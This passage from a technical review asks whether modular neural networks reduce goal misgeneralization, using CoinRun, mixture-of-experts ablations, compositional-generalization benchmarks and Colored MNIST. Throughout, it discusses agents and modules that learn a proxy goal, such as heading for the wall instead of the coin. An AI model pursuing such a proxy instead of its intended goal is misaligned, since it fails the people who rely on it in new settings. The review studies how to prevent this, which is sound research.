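Here λ is the strength of the association between the mode's inputs and outputs in the data, δ is the variation in its inputs, π₀ is the mode's starting strength and τ sets the time scale. Early in training a mode grows at the rate 2λ/τ, so the network learns the strongest association first. For a simulated example with eight objects and three copies of the label in the input, the formulas give λ as about 1.24, 0.41 and 0.22 for the three kinds of mode.

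The strongest mode mixes features with labels. Every red object also has a label, so the labels of the red objects together carry the information "red". A monolithic network therefore can't learn to get the turns from the features without also learning to get them partly from the labels. In the simulated example, the equations imply that the labels supply 3/11 of the signal for the turns, or about 27%.

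Giving the turns and the routines separate hidden layers does not change that share, because the layer that produces the turns still receives the labels. The network becomes systematic only if the designer also divides the inputs so that the module for turns receives only the features. Jarvis and colleagues prove that any label information left in that module's input prevents the network from becoming systematic.

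They also tried a less artificial task, in which a network saw three handwritten digits in a row and had to identify each digit and the whole number from 0 to 999. When both tasks shared layers, learning the whole numbers interfered with learning the digits. When each task had its own layers, with half as many filters, the network recognized the digits almost without error in both the training and test images. Both sets of layers received the whole image, so separating the outputs was enough here. One likely reason is that a picture of three digits contains no ready-made label for the whole number.

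This result implies that a module can specialize in a proxy for its intended task. Some networks answer questions about pictures by chaining modules, such as one that finds red things. Jarvis and colleagues point out that if many of the red things in training are Ferraris, that module may learn to detect the Ferrari logo. The network would then look for features of a car when asked for a red ball.

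Their remedy is to ensure that the only consistent correlation available to a module is the one it is supposed to learn. For a CoinRun agent, this would mean removing the wall from the input of the module that picks the destination. The designer would have to know the proxy in advance, and could then just move the coin in some training levels instead.

### Ablating the experts of a large language model

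Mixtures of experts are the most widely used modular networks. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested whether the experts in one such network, Command A+, specialize in areas such as mathematics, programming or French. Command A+, an open language model from the company Cohere, has 218 billion parameters and 128 experts. Its router picks 8 of these experts for each token (a word or fragment of a word), and one further expert is always on.

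The researchers first recorded which experts the router favoured for six subjects: mathematics, computer code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. For each subject they took the 16 most characteristic experts as a "family". Before ablating anything, they fixed the families and two criteria that a family had to meet to count as a module:

- Ablating it must harm its own subject more than ablating 16 random experts does. The bar was two standard deviations above the average for about ten random groups.
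- The worst harm to any other subject in the comparison must be at most a third of the harm to its own.

They then blocked the router from choosing the experts in a family and measured, in nats, how much worse the model became at predicting text. Nats are logarithmic, so a rise of 1.80 nats means the model's uncertainty about the next token grew about sixfold.

| Family | Harm to own subject (nats) | Bar set by random experts | Worst harm elsewhere | Preregistered rule | Stricter rule |
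|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 | Pass, by 0.002 | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 | Fail, by 0.009 | Fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not applicable | Fail | Fail |

Three families passed the preregistered rule, but only Arabic also passed a stricter version that allows for sampling error. Every family except general reasoning clearly mattered to its own subject. The others failed because they also mattered to other subjects, or because the result depended on how the researchers measured the harm.

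Ablating the Spanish module looked selective on one collection of texts, but on Wikipedia articles it also damaged Arabic. Ablating the mathematics family looked selective when the test was how well the model predicted correct solutions. When the model had to solve problems itself, the same ablation cut its score by 16 percentage points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning, though these tests had only 25 and 80 questions, respectively. Ablating the code family had no detectable effect on 60 programming problems, but it made the model much worse at predicting the text of such problems and also harmed its predictions in mathematics.

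Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic stands out because its script and vocabulary are easy to separate, whereas mathematics, code and reasoning share a good deal of computation. If so, the router separates text by its surface features more readily than by the kind of thinking it requires, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a goal in one expert. However, this result comes from a single model. The same procedure applied to another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did recover the distinct groups of language and task experts that earlier research had reported, although the published comparison covers only which experts the router chose, not the effects of ablating them.

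Redundancy makes such tests harder to interpret, because if almost any expert in a layer can be removed without much harm, a harmless deletion shows very little about what that expert did. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed individual experts from three smaller mixture-of-experts models and compared the damage with four statistics that developers use to judge an expert's importance, such as how often the router picks it. None of the statistics reliably predicted the damage in any of 60 tests. In one of the models, OLMoE, removing seven of the eight active experts from an early or middle layer raised the prediction error by less than 0.09 nats on average. The same removal in the last layer raised it by 0.43 nats.

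Dividing a network more finely may produce clearer specialization. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) studied the smallest possible experts, each of which can only add varying amounts of one fixed pattern to the model's internal signal. It reports that these experts have recognizable meanings and that interventions confirmed their roles.

A function can also be separable without being located in a particular group of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks and looked for a double dissociation, in which one ablation harms only the first of two tasks and another harms only the second. In one type of network, ablating groups of neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00, while ablating directions in the network's activity, each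 a weighted combination of many neurons, gave scores of up to 0.47.

So Command A+ may contain separable skills that ablating whole experts can't isolate. That would help researchers who want to find and edit a function, but it doesn't support the idea that the modules built into the architecture are the ones that matter, because the real divisions may cut across them.

### Training modules to specialize

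Most of the networks discussed so far had a modular structure but little pressure to use it. Several 2026 methods add that pressure and, unlike masking, don't require the developer to assign data to particular modules.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divides a layer of 512 neurons in an image classifier into four modules. For each image, only the module that responds most strongly stays on. The training objective has two extra terms, neither of which uses the image's correct label. One favours a clear winning module for each image, and the other prevents collapse by favouring equal use of the modules across many images.

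On a dataset with 100 image classes, the mutual information between an image's class and the winning module was 0.649 nats, out of a maximum of about 1.39 for four modules. It was 0.036 nats in an ordinary network whose layer the researchers divided into modules only for analysis. Similar classes, such as breeds of dog, tended to share a module. The modular network's accuracy was 57.84%, compared with 58.77% for the ordinary network. With 16 modules, accuracy fell to 56.81%, while a version with a learned router fell to 51.00%.

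Competition made the choice of module about 18 times as informative about the class, but in that layer it barely made the damage from removing a module more selective. Removing a module from the competitive network reduced accuracy by 22.4 percentage points on the classes that mainly used it and by 11.4 on the others, a gap of 11.0, compared with 10.6 in the ordinary network. The benefit was clearer in the next layer, where the gap was 18.2 points in the competitive network and 6.8 in the ordinary one.

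In a standard mixture of experts, each token can go to any expert, and the experts tend to specialize in things like prepositions and punctuation. In the 14-billion-parameter language model in *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), all the tokens in a document must instead share a limited pool of the model's 128 experts. Since a document usually has one subject, groups of experts come to specialize in subjects such as health or politics, without anyone labelling the documents.

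When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, EMO's score on that subject fell by about 1 percentage point, while a standard model's fell by more than 10. With an eighth of the experts, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. With all its experts, EMO did slightly worse than the standard model on most tests. It scored 57.9 against 59.7 on a group of tasks that require written answers, and 12.0 against 13.9 on school mathematics, but did slightly better on a broad test of knowledge, with 42.8 against 42.4.

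These results show that a small group of experts is sufficient for a subject, but not that the remaining experts contain no knowledge of it. A developer who wanted to remove a dangerous skill by switching off a group of experts would need evidence that the remaining experts lack that skill. Wang and colleagues mention switching off groups of experts only as a future possibility.

Sparsity can produce specialization even without preset modules. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks to do five arithmetic tasks at once, with a penalty on the size of every weight. They scored how far each important connection served a single task, with higher scores meaning more specialization. In the deepest of the three layers they examined, the median score was 0.883 with a strong penalty and 0.277 without one.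 The first layer remained largely shared across tasks. When they kept only a small set of connections chosen for one task, the network still did that task nearly as well as before but got worse at the others.

A different penalty, based on the squares of the weights, which shrinks large weights but seldom eliminates small ones, produced much less specialization. Shi and colleagues also defined the five tasks in advance and gave each its own outputs, so the network did not have to learn what the separate functions were.

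All three methods need differences between training examples or tasks for modules to divide up, and the cues behind goal misgeneralization often lack such differences. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits shown to their network match more often, specialization declined, because recognizing one digit already gave a module much of the information about the other. The coin and the wall in CoinRun are an extreme case, because they were together in every training level. Unless the designer intervenes, a network is probably least likely to assign separate modules to the cues it most needs to tell apart.

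## Do modular networks handle new combinations of familiar parts better?

A designer can intervene by using the same module in many different tasks. For example, a module that had to find coins in several games would often be trained on coins away from a wall. This gives some hope for enforced modularity, because tasks consist of recurring parts, such as finding an object or comparing two positions. If a module handles one part in many tasks, any given proxy for that part will be less reliable than it would be in a single task. Training should therefore push the module to learn the part itself, since no proxy would work in every task.

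A modular design doesn't guarantee any of these steps. Sharing parts between tasks helps only if the network's divisions match those of the tasks and each module specializes in its own part, which modules often fail to do.

For the proxy to become less consistent, the tasks have to differ in the right way. Suppose a module must report whether some feature is present. In one task a proxy matches the feature perfectly, but in the others it has nothing to do with the feature and gives the right answer only half the time. If T tasks use the module equally often, following the proxy leads to a wrong answer in a share

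(T − 1) / (2T)

of cases. That is 0 for one task, 25% for two and 45% for ten, so training soon penalizes the proxy. But if the proxy accompanies the feature in every task, the error stays at 0 however many tasks there are. Reuse brings the tasks' disambiguating examples to bear on one module, but it doesn't create any.

Finally, the module must not be able to tell the tasks apart. Otherwise it could learn to head for the wall in CoinRun and for the coin everywhere else. A monolithic network trained on the same tasks gets the same disambiguating examples but can more easily treat each task as a special case, so any benefit from modularity would come from making that harder.

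Researchers have tested this idea mostly through compositional generalization, by training networks on some combinations of parts and testing them on others.

### A network assembled for each question

Neural module networks, which date from 2016, answer questions about pictures by assembling a new network for every question from a stock of trained modules. For the question "Is the green object left of the 2?", the process has five steps:

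1. A program generator turns the question into a layout. Here the layout is a tree, in which "green" and "2" are two separate branches that meet at "left of".
2. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of numbers that describe what is where.
3. The module for "green" receives this grid and produces a new one, which should mark the green object. The module for "2" does the same for the digit.
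4. The module for "left of" receives both of these grids and compares the positions.
5. A classifier turns the result into yes or no.

The question "Is the 2 left of the red object?" would use the "2" and "left of" modules again.

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested modular networks on a dataset called SQOOP. Each picture contains five letters or digits in random positions, and each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 characters and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each first character with only one second character, which left 144 questions for training and 4,896 for testing. Every version had a million training examples, so the versions differed in the variety of their training questions but not in the amount of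 training data.

A network with the tree layout answered the new questions almost perfectly. Two networks without such a layout, MAC and FiLM, got 13.67% and 34.73% wrong, although both had error rates below 1% when training had covered every question. Guessing would get about half wrong.

The benefit also depended on how the modules were connected. When Bahdanau and colleagues connected the same modules in a chain, the network did barely better than guessing on new questions and worse than MAC and FiLM. The tree probably did better because its module for the first character never receives the name of the second, so it can't learn the pair as a unit. In the chain, the module for the second character has to work from the output of the module for the first. This fits Jarvis and colleagues' finding that what a module receives matters more than whether it has its own layers.

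MAC also found a good division by itself in 3 of 15 runs, depending on the random seed, and its error rate in those runs was about 0.5%. Some of its units had learned to focus on the first character and others on the second, much like the division that the tree network's designers had built in by hand.

The tree network had a large advantage because the researchers had specified how it would break up the question. To see whether training could find the layout, they built a network that could use either the tree or the chain, and let training adjust the probability of each. They tried this with modules in which each word had its own weights and with modules in which all words shared the main weights. The results for the hardest version of SQOOP depended heavily on the starting probability.

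| Type of module | Probability of tree at start | Probability of tree after training | Errors on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own weights | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.89% |
| Own weights | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.64% |
| Own weights | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.16% |
| Shared weights | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.54% |
| Shared weights | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.78% |
| Shared weights | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.41% |

Even a starting probability of 0.1 is generous, since a realistic problem would have far more than two possible layouts.

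In another experiment, the researchers fixed the tree but let training decide which word controlled which module. With one partner per character, these networks got 27.19% of new questions wrong on average. With two partners, the error rate fell to 2.82%, and nine of ten runs were almost perfect. A little more variety in training therefore gave much of the benefit of a hand-made design, just as a few randomly placed coins helped in CoinRun.

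### How finely to divide a network

If modules help, designers still have to decide how much each one should do. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, compared three options at each stage of the network: one module for all sub-tasks, one for each group of related sub-tasks (such as all questions about colour), or one for each sub-task (such as identifying green). They gave every network the correct layout, so that only the division into modules varied.

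The difference is easiest to see in the stage between the image encoder and the classifier. Leaving out constants and nonlinear steps, a module that serves several sub-tasks computes

f = W₁(γ ⊙ W₂s)

where s is the module's input, W₁ and W₂ are its main weights, and γ is a list of numbers specific to the sub-task, by which the module multiplies the intermediate values one by one. With one module for everything, "green" and "2" have the same W₁ and W₂ and differ only in γ. With one module per group, "green" shares its main weights with "red" but not with "2". With one module per sub-task, "green" shares no weights with anything.

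The researchers tested these designs on VQA-MNIST, a set of four tasks with pictures of handwritten digits. Each digit has one of ten values, five colours, three sizes and three levels of brightness, which makes 450 combinations. Some questions ask about a single property, such as whether an object is green, and others compare two objects or their positions. Training always used 210,000 examples but varied how many combinations they covered. Each property was guaranteed to appear in at least one combination in the narrowest setting and at least 20 in the broadest. The test pictures showed combinations that never appeared in training.

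All the networks were close to 100% accurate on new pictures of familiar combinations. On new combinations, their accuracy could be very low after training on only a few. Networks with one module per group did best, followed by those with one module per sub-task and then those with one module for everything. The gap between best and worst was about 15 percentage points in some cases.

Dividing the image encoder mattered most. A network with a separate encoder for each group and all other parts shared clearly beat a network with a shared encoder and all other parts divided by group. Dividing only the classifier gave no advantage.

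D'Amario and colleagues leave open why this happens, but the reuse argument is a plausible explanation. A shared encoder has to preserve colour, shape, size and brightness for any question that might follow. If green objects were always 2s or 7s in training, later modules can use the shape to recognize green. An encoder that serves only colour questions can discard the shape, which later modules then can't recover. But that encoder still receives the whole image, so it could itself learn that certain shapes go with green. An encoder that serves only the question "Is it green?" can rely on such a coincidence more easily than one that has to recognize all five colours on all the digits they came with. Grouping related sub-tasks would then balance keeping unrelated information apart with giving each module enough variety.

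A shortage of examples for each module does not seem to explain the results of the most finely divided networks. With 21 properties and evenly spread questions, each of 21 encoders would get only about 10,000 of the 210,000 examples. But when the researchers repeated two of the tasks with ten times as many examples and the same combinations, accuracy on new combinations did not improve, and dividing the encoder by group still helped.

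They then divided the encoder of an existing network, Vector-NMN, in the same way and tested it on CLEVR-CoGenT, a dataset of three-dimensional scenes. In training, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test, cubes and cylinders swap colours, so a network that judges shape partly by colour will make mistakes. Spheres can be any colour in both training and test.

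| Questions | Shared encoder | One encoder per group |
|---|---|---|
| All, familiar combinations | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| All, new combinations | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| Naming a shape, new combinations | 40% | 52% |
| Naming a colour, new combinations | 60% | 67% |
| Comparing two shapes, new combinations | 89% | 79% |

The divided encoder reduced the network's reliance on misleading combinations but did not remove it, and lowered accuracy on familiar combinations. These numbers also don't establish whether modular networks are better than monolithic ones because, as D'Amario and colleagues note, the correct layout gives a neural module network information that a monolithic network lacks.

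### Why small modules might need less data

*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang et al., 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect modular networks to have an advantage. Suppose a task's input has six dimensions, meaning roughly that six things about it can vary independently, and a network needs examples at ten values of each. Covering every combination takes a million (10⁶) examples. If the answer is a sum of six functions that each depend on one dimension, the network needs only 60 examples, ten for each function.

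In their model, the network's output is

ŷ(x) = (1/√K) · Σ ŷⱼ(Uⱼᵀx)

where K is the number of modules, x is an input with m dimensions, and Uⱼ reduces it to the b dimensions that module j receives. A monolithic network needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with m. For a modular network of a given size, the number needed to reach a given accuracy doesn't depend on m, provided that b stays fixed. The proof also assumes that the network has more than m·b parameters, so larger tasks still require larger networks and more data, but the growth is roughly proportional instead of exponential.

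The theorem makes three strong assumptions: the correct answer is a sum of functions that each depend on a few dimensions, the modules receive linear combinations of the inputs, and the whole network behaves as a linear function of its parameters. It also doesn't account for the difficulty of training. On an artificial task made of sine waves, an ordinary modular network did worse than a monolithic one. Boopathy and colleagues had to add a preliminary step, which looks for the module inputs that let the smallest weights fit the data. Their modular networks then did better than the monolithic ones, but the amount of data they needed still grew with the number of dimensions.

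They also tested new combinations. Each input consisted of six photographs, and the network had to name the class of each one. No combination of six classes in the test had occurred in training. The monolithic network got 42.56% of the photographs right, the ordinary modular network 45.26%, and the modular network with the preliminary step 49.90%. The gain was modest even though all the modules shared the same weights, which is a strong form of reuse.

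The theory gives no reason to expect a module to use the intended feature rather than a proxy. If the coin's position and the wall's position each take one dimension, a module that receives only the wall's position fits the CoinRun training levels with as few input dimensions as one that receives only the coin's.

### What monolithic networks can do with more data

Modularity may be unnecessary if large monolithic networks with varied training also generalize well. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained monolithic networks on artificial tasks, each of which combined a few parts from a fixed set. The networks received a description of the combination and had to produce the correct outputs. With 16 parts and up to three in each task, the networks' outputs accounted for between 95 and 100% of the variation in the correct outputs on new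 combinations, depending on how the researchers described the task. Performance improved with more training tasks and, when there were enough of them, with larger networks.

Redhardt and colleagues prove that a monolithic network can approximate all possible tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of available parts, even though the number of tasks grows exponentially with the number of parts in each one. Memorization alone therefore doesn't explain this success. The researchers could also identify a task's parts from the activity of networks that generalized well, so a network without built-in modules can represent the parts separately. They found the same in a grid world where the parts were reward functions and the network had to learn the best behaviour for each combination of rewards.

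But training had to include every part and connect the parts, so that no group appeared only with one another. Suppose that each task adds two numbers, one from each of two parts, and that training combines A₁ and A₂ only with B₁ and B₂, and A₃ and A₄ only with B₃ and B₄. A network could learn values for A₁ and A₂ that are 5 too high and values for B₁ and B₂ that are 5 too low. Every training answer would be correct, but the answer for A₁ with B₃ would be 5 too high. More examples of the same combinations wouldn't reveal the mistake. Redhardt and colleagues prove that, without connected parts, different sets of tasks can produce identical training data. This holds for any kind of network, so a modular design can't solve the problem without other information.

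Enlarging the network without adding data is less promising. *COGITAO* (2025), which introduces a set of visual reasoning tasks, reports that increasing network size from 1 million to 25 million parameters, with 100,000 training examples, did not significantly improve performance on new combinations. This may be consistent with Redhardt and colleagues' finding that larger networks helped when there was enough data.

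Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that the kind of data matters more than the amount. In one experiment, pictures varied in two properties, such as digit and colour, with three values each. Each value occurred with only one value of the other property, so a given digit always had the same colour. Even with four times as many pictures, the network's accuracy was 60 to 80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. This is unsurprising, because each property was a perfect proxy for the other.

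When Uselis and colleagues trained networks on fewer than about 10% of the combinations, the networks learned misleading features. When they used more than 75%, the internal representation of a picture was close to a sum of one pattern for each property, and accuracy on new combinations exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. If the representation is exactly such a sum and the patterns are sufficiently distinct, two combinations for each property value are enough to classify all the others correctly. Large pretrained image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, only partly had this structure.

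A lack of variety in training data seems to explain some failures that researchers had blamed on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Small transformers often learn to use a familiar word in a new position but fail to do the same with a familiar phrase structure. For instance, a model that has seen phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects in training may fail on "The pizza in the oven burned". Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, point out that the usual test datasets contain many words but few ways of building a phrase. They generated versions with different amounts of each kind of variety and found that variety was as strongly associated with success on structures as on words. They conclude that it is premature to blame the architecture.

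High scores on new combinations can also be misleading. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to strings of letters, such as sorting them or keeping only the vowels. Different sequences sometimes have the same effect. For example, sorting a string and then picking its most common letter gives the same result as doing the two steps in reverse order, so a model trained on one order can answer questions about the other without having learned to combine the functions.

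Models trained only on final answers got 70 to 80% right when every test sequence had the same overall effect as a training sequence, but their accuracy fell almost to zero when none did. Such exact duplicates can't explain the results of Redhardt and colleagues, who defined their tasks so that every combination was a different function. The parts of those tasks also add together instead of acting one after another, which may be easier to learn.

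Training models on the result of every step made them nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length, even without separate modules. A designer can therefore get some of the benefit of enforced modularity by supervising the steps instead of dividing the network. But these models also got worse as functions moved to positions where they had rarely appeared in training. They had partly associated each function with its usual position, much as a CoinRun agent associates the coin with the wall.

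Monolithic networks can handle new combinations if training covers the parts broadly enough. A suitable modular design mainly reduces the variety that training must provide, because the designer has already built in knowledge of how the task divides.

### Recombining a part and learning the right one

Tests on new combinations measure whether a network can put familiar parts together. They may not separate two correlated features, and goal misgeneralization depends on which of the two a module has learned. For example, a modular CoinRun agent might have one module for choosing a destination and others for jumping and avoiding monsters. If researchers tested it on thousands of new arrangements of obstacles and monsters but the coin was always by the wall, an agent whose destination module had learned "wall" could still get a perfect score.

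Some combination tests separate features that were tied together in training, which makes them closer to tests of goal misgeneralization. In CLEVR-CoGenT, shape and colour are tied for cubes and cylinders, and even the network with a divided encoder named only 52% of shapes correctly when the colours changed. D'Amario and colleagues also made a harder version of SQOOP in which each training picture contained only the two characters in the question, and each character always appeared with the same partner. A module could then find one character by looking for the other. In neural module networks with the tree layout, the first character's module isn't given the second character's name, but the second character is still in the picture. These networks were almost perfect on the original version, but their accuracy fell to 84% with one shared module and 88.5% with a module for each sub-task.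 They still did better than FiLM, at 77%, and MAC, at 66%.

These networks are classifiers, not agents, so even the closest of these results are indirect evidence about goal misgeneralization. In an agent, reusing modules could also spread a wrong goal to new tasks. If a module meant to go to the coin had learned to go to the wall, the agent would pursue the wrong goal in every new task that used the module.

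## Do modular networks rely less on misleading features?

Researchers can find out which of two correlated features a network relies on by reversing the correlation. In training, a feature such as colour usually indicates the correct answer, and in the test it usually indicates the wrong one. A network that relies on colour then does worse than guessing, while one that relies on the intended feature does about as well as before.

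The standard example is Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). The network sees a handwritten digit and has to say whether it is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Arjovsky and colleagues prepared the images in three steps:

1. They labelled each digit as low or high.
2. They switched a random quarter of the labels, so a network that judged perfectly by shape would agree with 75% of them.
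3. They coloured each image red or green to match its label, with some exceptions. The exceptions made up 20% of one part of the training data, 10% of the other part and 90% of the test data.

Judging by colour alone therefore gives the right label for about 85% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over the training examples, which favours relying on colour, and the resulting network got 17.1% of the test images right.

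Colored MNIST is only loosely comparable to goal misgeneralization. Its networks are classifiers, and a quarter of their training labels contradict the intended rule, so a network that classifies by colour scores better in training than one that classifies by shape. This makes the task closer to reward misspecification. The task is also easier than CoinRun in one way, because shape and colour disagree in many training images, whereas CoinRun's coin was always at the wall during training.

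### What several training environments add

The method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, invariant risk minimization, makes use of the difference between the two parts of the training data, which they call environments. Colour gives the right label for 80% of the images in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape gives it for 75% in both. The method looks for features whose relationship with the label is the same everywhere. In its practical version, training minimizes

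Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw)² ], with the slope taken at w = 1

where Φ is the network's output, Rₑ is its loss in environment e, w is a number that multiplies the output, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Raising w makes the network more confident and lowering it makes it less so. If the slope isn't zero, the network's confidence is wrong for that environment.

Trained on equal amounts of data from both environments, a network that uses only colour settles on a confidence of 85%, which is too high for one environment and too low for the other. Its slope is ln(0.85/0.15) × 0.05, or about 0.087, in one environment and −0.087 in the other. A network that uses shape can have the right confidence, 75%, in both environments, so its slope is zero. The colour network's squared slope is only 0.0075, but the penalty weight in the Colored MNIST experiment was about 91,000, according to *Fishr* (Rame,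 Dancette and Cord, 2021). The colour network would therefore incur a penalty of almost 700 in each environment, while its ordinary loss would be only about 0.14 lower than the shape network's.

Invariant risk minimization raised the test accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9%. But it requires each training example to be labeled with its environment, and the proxy must be more reliable in some environments than in others. In CoinRun, the wall was a perfectly reliable proxy in every training level, so the method would not penalize relying on it, however the levels were divided into environments.

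The method can also fail on less extreme problems. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that it can perform much worse when the misleading correlation is strong. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple example with two binary features in which the practical version of the method does worse than ordinary training.

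### Penalties for specialization and reuse

The most direct test of whether a modular structure reduces reliance on a misleading feature is an early one. Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*, a short student paper with preliminary results, trained networks with a switch on every connection. Each switch has a probability π of being on, which training adjusts along with the weights. Two penalties on these probabilities are meant to produce a modular network:

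S₁ = Σ (Σ π)²

S₂ = Σ √(Σ π²)

The inner sums run over one unit's outgoing connections, and the outer sums run over all units. Ashok and colleagues intend S₁ to encourage specialization by making each unit connect to only a few units in the next layer. They intend S₂ to encourage reuse by removing units that few others use.

The two penalties partly conflict. Suppose a layer needs four connections, each with a probability of 1. If they all come from one unit, S₁ is 4² = 16 and S₂ is √4 = 2. If they come from four different units, S₁ and S₂ are both 4. Reducing S₁ therefore favours spreading the connections out, while reducing S₂ favours concentrating them, so the outcome depends on the weight given to each penalty.

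The researchers added the penalties to ordinary training and to invariant risk minimization. They used a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns, and a fully connected network. The networks had the following accuracy on the Colored MNIST test.

| Training method | Convolutional network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.23% | 34.27% |
| Ordinary with penalties | 38.20% | 36.91% |
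| Invariant risk minimization | 67.69% | 72.58% |
| Invariant risk minimization with penalties | 71.88% | 75.59% |

In the convolutional network, the penalties alone added 3.0 percentage points, while invariant risk minimization alone added 32.5. Using both added 4.2 points more than invariant risk minimization alone. With only the penalties, both networks still did worse than guessing, so colour still misled them.

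These gains are consistent but uncertain, because the paper gives a single figure for each setting and no error bars. The highest score, 75.59%, is slightly above the 75% that a network ignoring colour should get in the standard version of the test, but chance could explain that difference with 10,000 test images. On a second dataset, with rotated digits, the penalties raised scores that were already above 94% by 0.2 to 1.0 points. Ashok and colleagues also don't report whether the penalties made the networks more specialized.

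We would expect the penalties to have a small effect. The researchers hoped to keep the features that are useful in all the training environments, but colour is useful in both of them. The penalties count connections and don't use any information about the environments, so they don't encourage the network to remove a colour detector that many other units use. Invariant risk minimization does better because it compares how reliable colour is in each environment.

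### Better parts inside a biased network

A network that relies on colour may still contain parts that could recognize shape. In *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) looked for such parts using a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, in which the digit's shape is enough to determine the label. The intended rule is therefore correct throughout training, which makes the test closer to goal misgeneralization.

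An ordinary network came to rely on colour during training. A search then found a mask that switched off some of its connections, leaving a subnetwork that did better on the test than the whole network. The biased network therefore still had some of what it needed to recognize the digits.

However, Zhang and colleagues found this subnetwork using data with the same distribution as the test data. For a CoinRun agent, this would mean searching for the mask using levels in which the coin had moved, and a developer who had such levels could add them to the training data instead. The search is also a form of training, since it adjusts many switches to fit the new data, so it may have partly built a digit recognizer rather than found one.

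Zhang and colleagues also propose a method, modular risk minimization, that trains the full network, searches for a small subnetwork with the desired properties, and retrains that subnetwork from its starting weights. The search can use the training data alone, though the researchers also tested an "oracle" version that receives extra information about the test conditions. *Training Debiased Subnetworks With Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2023) argues that this kind of pruning needs enough examples known to contradict the misleading feature, and that standard pruning unavoidably leaves a performance gap when the misleading correlation is strong.

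Pruning after training also comes too late if the network has hardly learned the intended feature. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore limit the number of active connections throughout training. They found that invariant risk minimization can fail in large networks because these can fit every training example, after which neither the loss nor the penalty favors the intended feature. On Colored MNIST, test accuracy with invariant risk minimization fell as the networks grew beyond 160 hidden units. Limiting the active connections improved accuracy by up to 29% over the best earlier methods.

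Their explanation is that misleading and random features usually far outnumber the intended ones, so a small network has no room for them all. Limiting the network's size works less well against a single strong proxy. "Go right" probably needs less capacity than "find the coin", so a tight limit could favour the wrong goal.

Another method removes suspect parts of a network during training without requiring anyone to specify which feature is misleading. In *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) assume that examples with an unusually low loss are dominated by the misleading feature, and they prune the directions in the network that respond most to those examples. Their network reached 93.42% accuracy on the ten-class version of Colored MNIST, within 0.62 points of the best possible result in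 their comparison. But the method depends on the misleading feature being easier to learn than the intended one, and would prune the intended feature if that were easier.

### Mixtures of experts on unfamiliar images

The evidence from realistic images is more favourable to modular networks, but it concerns the broader problem of domain generalization. Researchers train a network on some kinds of data, such as photographs and paintings, and test it on another kind, such as sketches. Misleading features are one reason this is difficult, but researchers don't deliberately reverse any of them in the test data.

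*Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Are Domain Generalizable Learners* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2022) modifies a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small patches and relates them to one another. In two of its later layers, the researchers replaced the block that processes each patch with a set of experts and a router. They compared this network with the unmodified transformer and with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, using ordinary training for all three.

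| Dataset | What changes in the test | ResNet-50 | Ordinary transformer | Transformer with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style of picture | 85.7% | 86.2% | 88.1% |
| VLCS | Photo collection | 77.4% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| OfficeHome | Style of picture | 67.5% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| TerraIncognita | Location of wildlife camera | 47.2% | 42.0% | 48.5% |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | 41.2% | 47.3% | 48.7% |
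| SVIRO | Car model | 85.7% | 89.6% | 90.3% |
| Camelyon | Hospital | 93.1% | 91.1% | 93.7% |
| FMoW | Region of the world | 40.6% | 44.8% | 46.6% |

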